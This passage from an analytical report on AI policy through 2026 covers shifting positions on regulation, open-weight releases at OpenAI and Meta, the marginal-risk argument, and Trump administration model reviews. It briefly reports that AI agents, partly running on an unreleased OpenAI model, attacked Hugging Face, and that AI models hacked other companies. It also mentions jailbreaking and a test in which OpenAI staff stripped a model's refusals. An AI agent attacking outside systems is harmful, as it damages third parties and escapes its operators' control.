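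Musk's reported lobbying in May 2026 is harder to explain. According to press reports, he was among those who urged the White House not to go ahead with its planned order on testing frontier models, which concerned the kind of danger he had been describing since 2014. These reports describe private conversations, so they are weaker evidence than a court filing or a public post. If they are right, the most likely cause is commercial interest. SpaceX, his rocket company, had bought xAI in February and would sell its shares to the public in June, so a new federal review would have come at a bad moment. Loyalty to Trump doesn't explain the lobbying, because the order was the administration's own.

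In September Musk's entire reply to Amodei's first essay was "Dario is right". Altman replied to the same essay by promising to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk backed the argument without outlining any policy. Musk also gave no reason, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind since May or thought that slowing down and testing were separate issues.

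### What competition explains, and what each step cost

| Step | Cost to Anthropic or Musk |
|---|---|
| Musk signs the pause letter, 2023 | Almost none, as xAI had nothing to pause |
| Anthropic's second letter on SB 1047, 2024 | Some, as it accepted a real liability, though in hesitant terms |
| Musk backs SB 1047, 2024 | Probably real, as the bill would have reached xAI |
| Anthropic opposes the ban on state laws, 2025, and funds Public First Action, 2026 | $20 million and the hostility of the White House |
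| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | Some reputation for caution, in return for freedom to continue |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | By Amodei's account, a large part of a lead of several months |
| Musk writes "Dario is right", September 2026 | None |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November 2026 | At least six weeks, by its own account |
| Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait, November 2026 | Probably a few days of progress per model |

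Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Mythos than by any other of these steps. In an October 2026 post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the decision likely gave up "a significant chunk" of the company's lead. thezvi is more guarded about such claims. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances outsiders can't see.

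Competition explains much of why Anthropic weakened its own promises and asked for stricter regulation. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but a law that slows them all lets it keep its place and gives everyone more time. A company that believes this would drop a promise to pause on its own and ask the government to bind the whole industry, as Anthropic did in 2026. A company that cared only about profit might also drop the promise, but it would be much less likely to want officials to have the power to halt its training or states to be able to add further rules.

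Musk's positions have depended more on whether a rule would soon affect his own business. He wanted oversight when he had no AI company and a pause when he had barely started one, and he reportedly opposed federal testing weeks before a huge share sale. His support for SB 1047 is the exception. It suggests that he is sincerely worried about AI but has not reliably acted on that worry.

Anthropic made its strictest requests, in June and November 2026, while it was at or near the front of the field, so it has not yet faced the hardest test of its sincerity, which would be making them while behind. Under the policy it adopted in February, it could stop delaying as soon as it lost a significant lead.

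## Why did companies reverse themselves on open weights?

OpenAI promised openness when it started, gave it up, and partly returned to it in 2025. Meta published the weights of its best models, kept the next one closed, and then published that one too. Both companies usually said they were closing models for safety and opening them for the public good, but their competitive positions were also changing.

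### OpenAI closes its models

In December 2015, OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit and said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, share any patents with the world, and "freely collaborate" with others. Musk, its co-chair, thought openness would make AI safer. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes his argument that the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate the rest.

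Privately, OpenAI's founders expected the openness to end. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI was announced, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever feared that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system, but he wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment (UPI 2024).

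OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it chose the emails that helped its case. But the date shows that Sutskever had a safety argument for closing years before OpenAI had a product to protect. Money became a second reason once the founders realized, by early 2017, that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

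OpenAI first withheld a model in February 2019, when it released only a much smaller version of GPT-2. The full model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote it with four others.

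OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. In May 2019 it justified releasing the second size partly by saying that many groups could already train a similar model. In November it published the full model. A Cornell University survey had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but other groups had already published larger models. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that successful copies had made withholding the model pointless.

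OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it gave up little revenue by releasing the weights. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an interface that let customers use the model without having the weights. It gave three reasons for this: the revenue would pay for research, most people could not afford to run so large a model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

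With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped describing how it built its models. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that the main reason was "simply a competitive environment". Vincent reports in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that he said safety was not yet as important a reason as competition but would become one. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that publishing powerful AI was unwise.

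A month later he told a Stanford audience that openness does prevent the builders of AI from concentrating power in their own hands, according to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He still thought it would be irresponsible to publish the powerful models of the future, a belief that had hardly changed since 2016. In 2023 he disowned a public position that he had privately expected to drop, and competition best explains why OpenAI dropped it when it did.

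### DeepSeek's effect

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed almost as well as o1, then OpenAI's best released model. R1's license let anyone use, alter and sell it. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

Eleven days after R1 appeared, Altman answered questions on Reddit. Asked about publishing weights, he replied, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reported that in the same session he conceded OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in previous years.

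Evidence that AI is becoming more powerful usually makes people more cautious about releasing it, but OpenAI mostly learned from R1 how capable its rivals were. A company could keep its weights secret and still lose most of its lead, so secrecy was worth less than Altman had assumed. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that R1 was only the most visible of several causes. They said that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify staying fully closed as its competitors caught up.

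Other companies changed course too. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025 Baidu promised to publish the weights of its next main model, and it did so that June. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company that had kept its strongest models closed, published the weights of one in July. The timing and direction of these changes suggest that R1 influenced them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, responded to R1 in January 2025 by writing that the United States should tighten its limits on selling chips to China, and Anthropic kept its weights closed.

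OpenAI took six months to act on Altman's remark. In July 2025 he delayed the promised model for more safety tests, because published weights "can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). On August 5 the company released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one came close on the company's main reasoning tests to o4-mini, which OpenAI had been selling since April.

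Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could make it dangerous. Its staff trained a version on biology and hacking data and removed its tendency to refuse. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), even this version did not reach the level that the company classed as high risk, and three outside expert groups reviewed the method. This was a more demanding check than OpenAI had made on GPT-2.

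OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) gave mostly political reasons for releasing open weights. The company wanted other countries to build on American models instead of "autocratic" ones, and it called widely used models a form of soft power. It also noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published two weeks earlier, favored open weights.

OpenAI's reversal was smaller than the phrase "wrong side of history" suggests. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company kept its most valuable technology to itself. Two days after gpt-oss, it released its new flagship, GPT-5, without the weights. Since then OpenAI has in effect released the weights of models below the frontier and sold access to those at it. It drew the same line in 2026, when it asked Congress to leave most open models out of frontier rules.

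### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Meta's record is harder to follow because Zuckerberg has explained it at length each time and given different reasons. In July 2024 he published the essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" along with the weights of Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model. In July 2025 he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave investors further reasons on a call that day. In August 2026 he defended openness again in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay.

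| | July 2024 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Open models are safer because more people can inspect them | New dangers call for care over what to publish | Wide access keeps any one company or government from having too much power |
| Cost | Outside developers will improve Llama and make it cheaper to run | The largest models are too big for most outsiders to use | American developers face obstacles, including over training data, that Chinese ones do not |
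| Rivalry | Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed platform, and it does not sell access to models | Publishing might mainly help competitors | American open models should be the best in the world |

The reasons based on rivalry changed with Meta's circumstances, as one would expect. The safety reasons are more suspicious. Evidence of danger grew steadily between 2024 and 2026, but Zuckerberg went from treating openness as a protection to treating it as a risk and back again. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only four weeks before his August essay. If he had been responding to evidence about capabilities, he should have been most cautious in 2026.

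In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities had changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible. His 2025 letter is consistent with that condition. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without the weights, and six months later it published the weights of a version of the same model. Worse incidents had come to light in between, so the model can't have become safer to publish, though extra safety training may have helped a little.

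Meta's market troubles fit the dates better. Llama 4 disappointed developers in the spring of 2025, and Zuckerberg then spent billions on new staff and a new lab. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read that July's letter as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. A year later, Meta still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese companies had taken over much of the open-weight field. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that the return to openness might be an attempt to regain momentum and reassure investors, and that it gave Meta a political argument for government support.

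Meta may also have kept Muse Spark closed only while its new lab was getting established. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) had reported in April that open releases would resume, so the company apparently never meant the closure to be permanent.

Zuckerberg published the August essay alongside Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. He told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". In the essay, he imagined that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their own systems. Musk had made nearly the same argument for OpenAI in 2015.

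Zuckerberg's argument works better for lawyers, another of his examples, than for hackers. Both sides in a lawsuit appear in the same court, but a hacker needs to find one hole before the system's owner does, and many owners are slow to install fixes. Zuckerberg seems to know this, because he proposed that labs give the government versions of new models before training ends, so that engineers could find and fix weaknesses first. He also wrote that defenders would have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models. So the safety of his plan depends on defenders having advantages that others lack, although its stated principle is that everyone should have the same tools.

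Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, objected more directly in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), noting that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. In his best reply, which concerns the attack on Hugging Face, Zuckerberg wrote that companies dealing with such incidents had used open models to patch their systems. This shows that open models help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than they help attackers.

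On October 15 Meta published Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that it could run on two high-end desktop computers. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because others could alter it, and said it had met the company's own release criteria. In August Zuckerberg had promised to let Meta's independent board approve such criteria and check releases against them. The board's review would be a real constraint if the board used it to stop a release.

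Publishing such a large model cost Meta more than publishing Glimmer, but Meta recovers part of the cost through the license. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model. Small developers can use it freely, but cloud companies need Meta's consent to build a business on it.

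### Do followers open and leaders close?

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that when Zuckerberg made his case for openness in 2024, doubters said Meta had adopted this position because it was late to AI and wanted to undercut the leaders. This suggests that, in general, a leading company has more to lose by publishing its weights, because it gives up income from selling access to its model. A company that is behind has less to sell, and giving its model away can win it users and lower the price the leader can charge.

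| Company and date | Standing | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Ahead in text generation | Withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months | Fake news, impersonation and spam |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Clear leader | Closed GPT-4 and kept its design secret | Competition, with safety to matter more later |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Near the front, with a smaller lead | Opened gpt-oss, kept its flagship closed | Wider access on American terms |
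| Meta, July 2024 | Behind | Opened Llama 3.1, its largest model | Independence from rivals; safety through inspection |
| Meta, April 2026 | Behind | Kept Muse Spark closed | Care over new dangers, in the 2025 letter |
| Meta, August–October 2026 | Behind | Opened Muse Glimmer, then Muse Spark | Balance of power; competition with China |
| Mistral (France), September 2023 | New entrant | Opened its first model | An open alternative to a few closed labs |
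| Mistral, February 2024 | Behind | Closed its best model, Mistral Large | Sales would pay for research |
| xAI, from March 2024 | Behind | Opened Grok-1, later only older models | Musk: open each version once the next is out |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Behind, but close | Opened R1, its best model | Secrecy gives only a temporary advantage; openness attracts talent |
| Alibaba, from August 2023 | Behind the American labs | Opened most Qwen models, closed some of the strongest | Open models bring customers to its cloud business |

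The rule about leaders holds up well. No company in the table published its best model while that model led the field. Even GPT-2 fits, since larger models were available by the time OpenAI released it in full. The gpt-oss release is a partial exception because OpenAI was near the front, but it chose a model it could give away without losing much.

The rule that companies release their weights when they are behind is much weaker. Meta was behind when it closed Muse Spark, and Mistral closed its best model within a year of its founding. Musk has criticized OpenAI for secrecy and sued it, but xAI keeps its newest models closed. Anthropic was a small company behind OpenAI in 2023 and has never published the weights of any Claude model. DeepSeek doesn't fit the full rule either. By October 2026 its models set the standard among open ones, according to Financial Express, and they still came with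 permissive licenses.

What a company sells predicts its position on open weights better than its rank does. Anthropic sells access to its models, so publishing them would undercut its business. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and Alibaba earns money from cloud computing whichever model its customers run. A hedge fund finances DeepSeek, so the company needs income from its models less than other startups do. Mistral closed a model when it needed revenue, and Meta's license for Muse Spark Open reserves for Meta the one use that would compete with it for paying customers.

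Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed doesn't fit this explanation well either, because advertising still funded everything. The reason may be Zuckerberg's worry in 2025 about helping competitors, since Meta had just spent heavily to catch up and presumably did not want to share the result immediately. Safety may also have mattered, but nothing Meta published shows that it delayed releasing the weights because of a specific test.

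### The marginal-risk argument

Companies usually defend a release with the marginal-risk argument, which counts only the harm an open model makes possible beyond what misusers could already do with search engines, textbooks, other open models, or closed models whose safeguards they can evade. A model that repeats a textbook's account of a virus adds almost no risk, but one that helps a beginner work out why an experiment failed could add a lot, because that help normally requires an expert.

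OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2 in May 2019. In early 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers turned the argument into a procedure. An assessor names a threat, then estimates how easily people could already carry it out and how well existing defenses would stop it. The assessor then examines the evidence that open weights make the threat easier to carry out, and considers whether defenders could adapt. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped part of this procedure, often the comparison with existing tools.

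OpenAI used the same reasoning in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company tested whether attackers could make the model dangerous, and also asked whether releasing it would greatly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. A company that uses this test has an interest in the result, but outsiders can repeat it because all the models compared are public.

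The argument also shaped US policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's essay. NTIA assessed the marginal risks and benefits of open models and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them, but did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs that the risk had passed a set level, and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access to weights.

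A year later, Trump's AI Action Plan also declined to restrict open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to encourage open models because foreign governments and businesses might adopt them. It ordered tests of frontier models for national security risks but dropped NTIA's proposal to restrict open weights if the evidence changed. Since administrations of both parties declined to impose restrictions, party alignment explains little of the outcome. NTIA had asked whether open models were dangerous enough to restrict, whereas the Action Plan treated them mainly as a way to compete with China. R1 was released between the two documents.

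### A shorter gap between open and closed models

The result of the comparison with existing tools changes with the gap between open and closed models. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. Estimates from 2026 are shorter still, but some come from people with a stake in the issue. According to Axios, Zuckerberg's August essay treats leads as a matter of weeks, but he was arguing against any policy that would delay American releases. Meta's own record gives his estimate some support, since the company published a version of Muse Spark nine weeks after Nolan described Muse Spark 1.2 as its most advanced model on the market.

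A short gap strengthens the case for any single release. If a Chinese company has already published a comparable model, an American company adds little danger by publishing its own, and a US rule against publishing would not remove the Chinese model. According to Financial Express, DeepSeek's models were still ahead of other open models when Meta released Muse Spark Open, so by this reasoning that release probably added little risk.

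But a short gap also leaves defenders less time. Anthropic held back Mythos from April to June 2026 because of its hacking skills. An open model with similar skills would appear around April 2027 if open models trail by a year, but in July 2026, a month after Mythos's general release, if they trail by three months. Epoch's figures average many abilities, and open models may lag more or less in hacking than in the rest, but holding a model back can't give defenders much more time than the gap.

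The comparison can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a beginner has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack and that each new open model makes success 1.3 times as likely as before. The first release adds 0.3 percentage points, which looks negligible. After ten releases the chance is about 14%, although no single release added more than about three points. Each company could truthfully say that its own model added little risk.

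Policymakers could avoid this by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what a beginner could do in 2023, as well as with the latest open model. Bengio's turn toward limiting access to powerful systems (section 2) makes more sense against the fixed baseline, because he was judging where a series of releases would lead. Policymakers still could not tell from that baseline which release to stop, though, and a country that stopped its own companies from releasing models would still face the models that others published.

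Sutskever predicted that everyone would soon see that publishing AI was unwise, but this had not happened by 2026. After his prediction, OpenAI, Meta and several Chinese companies all published strong models, and two US administrations declined to stop them. He may still be right about the danger, since he was talking about models that could easily cause great harm, and OpenAI's tests found that gpt-oss was not one of them.

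## Why did the Trump administration take up model reviews it had rejected?

After promising throughout 2025 not to interfere with the AI industry, the Trump administration began deciding in 2026 when American companies could release their strongest closed models. In June it forced two Anthropic models off the market and pressed OpenAI to limit a launch to about 20 approved partners. It did not restrict open-weight models.

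### What the administration rejected in 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote in August that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models were converging in ability and none was pulling far ahead. In October he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators (section 4).

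The administration also wanted states to stop regulating AI. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed the order described in section 1, in which he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws officials considered burdensome.

In 2025 the Trump administration opposed any legal duty on developers, but it had not rejected testing. Officials renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", but CAISI went on testing models with their developers' consent. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The order Trump signed in June 2026 was a modest change from the administration's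 2025 position, but the restrictions that followed were a very large one.

### What Mythos showed officials

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find very complicated flaws in software. Before attackers can use a flaw to break in, they have to work out how, which is called writing an exploit. This usually takes skilled people some time, which gives defenders a chance to install a fix. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Mythos could also write exploits, so attackers would need much less time, and Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws.

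Anthropic gave the model to the US government and, through a program called Project Glasswing, to a small group of technology companies and financial institutions. The White House stopped Anthropic from adding more companies, according to press reports summarized in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Officials were therefore already controlling who could use a commercial model in the spring, before Trump had signed anything.

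Hacking is probably the AI danger that a skeptical government can most easily accept. Officials can check on their own systems whether a flaw in a program lets a tester in. By contrast, nobody can safely demonstrate that a model would help a terrorist make a virus, and the fear that AI will escape human control depends on forecasts. Officials also didn't need to trust Anthropic, which benefits when people think its models are powerful. Kahn reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

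Officials reacted quickly. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that he and his colleagues were working on Mythos and its successors "almost full-time". He wanted developers to prove such models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can block a drug's sale, so Hassett was describing licensing, which his colleagues had spent a year attacking. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

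### The order that Trump called off

The draft order that officials finished in May was much milder than Hassett's comparison had suggested. Developers could choose to give national security agencies a new model up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

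Sacks had left his White House post in late March, but he attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then called Trump on the morning of the ceremony without anyone else knowing, according to one official. Politico reported that he feared a voluntary review would become licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called as well, though according to TechRound, Musk and Meta have both denied being the deciding factor. Musk's company xAI had agreed only weeks earlier to let CAISI evaluate its models, so if he did lobby against the order, he can't have objected to government testing itself (section 4 discusses his motives).

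The critics had a fair point about the 90-day window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials who kept each model for the full 90 days would have had about six under review at any time, and CAISI has a small staff and budget. With a 30-day window, they would have had about two.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They argued that without an agreed process, the government would still get involved, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. When a dangerous model appeared, officials would have to improvise under heavy political pressure, which the two called "a recipe for overreach".

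Trump signed a version of the order on June 2, 12 days after calling it off. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the May draft as nearly identical. The clearest difference is that the window shrank from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter window and says he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for a clause stating that the order creates no licensing system. But Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same clause from the leaked May draft, so Sacks probably won that concession before his phone call, which seems to have shortened the window by 60 days.

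### The June order beside Biden's

The Federal Register published both orders, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), so they are easy to compare.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; models that evade human control | Hacking |
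| Models covered | Until officials set other criteria, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | Those above a classified threshold, as decided by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| What developers must do | Keep the government informed about training plans, protection of the weights and results of safety tests | Nothing |
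| What developers may do | Not addressed | Give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Tests | Guidelines for developers' own tests, and government tools to check for nuclear, biological and other threats | Classified government benchmarks for hacking ability |
| Computing power | Owners of very large clusters report them; cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models | Nothing |
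| Government's own systems | Pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws | Faster defense of federal networks, and a clearinghouse where government and industry find and patch flaws |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required, and the order disclaims any authority to require it |
| Legal basis for duties on companies | The Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defense, and emergency powers for the cloud rules | None, since taking part is voluntary |

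Trump restored very little of what he had revoked. He did not bring back the reporting requirements or the rules for computing clusters and cloud companies. His new order omits biological weapons and loss of control, although his AI Action Plan had covered biological risks. It also leaves out other aims of Biden's order, including protection against discrimination and support for workers.

The overlap on hacking is close, however. Biden's definition of a dangerous model, written two and a half years before Mythos appeared, included models that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws. That describes Mythos well, and the 2023 rules would have required Anthropic to report its test results on this ability. The requirement would have added little in this case, because Anthropic told the government anyway, but it would have mattered more with a developer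 that preferred not to.

The June order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it lets officials examine a model itself if the developer agrees, while Biden's would have given them reports about it. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

Law firms disagreed about how much the order changed policy. Lathrop GPM wrote that it reinforced the administration's view that heavy regulation must not stifle innovation, while McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* treated it as a change of direction. Both readings are defensible, because the order created no duties but gave the security agencies a standing role in reviewing commercial AI.

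### Restrictions without published rules

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These controls normally limit what a company may supply to foreigners, but here they ended public access to both models. Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the concern was jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its chief executive was probably not simply trying to hurt a rival.

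Axios also quotes a source who thinks the government might have avoided the controls if it and the companies had already agreed on how to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The Biden rules that Trump scrapped had asked companies to report whether people could jailbreak their models. Those reports would have given officials some experience before they faced a hard case, though reports alone wouldn't have produced an agreed scale.

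On June 26 the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why. The same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that OpenAI had the government's permission for a wide release, though the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. That may be formally true, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products.

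Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contrasts the arrangement with the June order's disclaimer of licensing. The think tank is close to the Democrats and has reason to oppose Trump, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also called the arrangement licensing in practice and expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. The disclaimer gave companies little protection. It begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a licensing requirement, so it limits only that section and leaves every other legal power intact, including export controls. Another clause denies companies any rights enforceable in court, so a developer presumably could not sue if a review lasted longer than 30 days.

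Sacks was right in May that a voluntary review might turn into something like licensing, but officials used an older law before the review system existed, so the review wasn't the cause. Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvised decisions fits what happened in June better than Sacks's does.

On August 4, officials showed the finished review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) describes its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, based on accounts from people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had defined neither term. Developers may hand over a model that is nearly ready for launch for up to 30 days, and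 they reportedly have to limit their own employees' access to it during that time. That would address a gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were partly running on a model OpenAI had not released.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. This could help companies that publish weights by sparing them review, or hurt them if customers prefer models that the government has checked. The framework also lets officials help choose which trusted partners get a model early, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that the June order provides no criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access before an election. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but outsiders couldn't have detected it.

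### Why executives asked for formal rules

In late June, executives at leading AI companies told Politico that Trump's case-by-case approach was doing them more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). One executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas, of a trade association that represents leading AI companies, said the industry wanted a real process instead of "an ad hoc process and a one-off license", and would accept either an executive order or legislation. One possible route to legislation was a draft AI bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had released for comment two days after the June order, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*.

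The executives were probably complaining about the uncertainty of the reviews rather than their length. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and the reported permission for a wide one, less than half the 30 days in Trump's voluntary program. A company can plan around a known wait by booking computing power for the right week and telling customers when to expect the product. But in June no company knew when a review would end, what test it had to pass or whether a rival would face the same test. The Fable 5 case was worse because the government withdrew a model that customers could already use, and businesses will hesitate to build on a model that may suddenly disappear.

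Companies also had little power to object. One policy adviser who works with the labs told Politico that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells", because lobbying too hard might bring export controls or other retaliation. Written rules would give them something to appeal to. A statute would do this better than an executive order, because companies can usually challenge its misuse in court and the next president can't revoke it the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

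Commercial interest explains this request as well as it explains OpenAI's June plan (section 3), because without written rules companies now faced unexplained decisions by officials. Nothing in the executives' reported remarks suggests that they had become more worried about AI. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, said the Trump administration had imposed "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", though it had begun to relax its control by the time the story appeared.

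The industry's change of position may also be smaller than Politico's report suggests. Politico did not name the executives who asked for rules in June, so readers can't tell whether they had paid for the campaign against such rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the May draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed it. Some of the apparent shift may come from reporters hearing from a different part of the industry.

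### What moved the administration

Evidence of what AI models could do explains the spring's events better than any other single cause. Officials began working on a review within weeks of Mythos, after a year of showing no interest in anything similar. The June order dealt almost entirely with hacking, the one danger that Mythos had clearly demonstrated, and left out dangers that safety advocates had been describing for years. If their arguments had persuaded the administration, the order would probably have covered more of those dangers.

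Sacks, the loudest opponent of regulation in the White House, left in late March, just before Mythos appeared. With him gone, Trump might have moved toward reviews even without Mythos. But Sacks still had enough influence to stop a signing with a phone call. He couldn't stop the order altogether, even though Trump shared his dislike of regulation, which suggests that something other than his departure created the pressure for it. If he had stayed, he might have kept the draft from reaching a signing ceremony.

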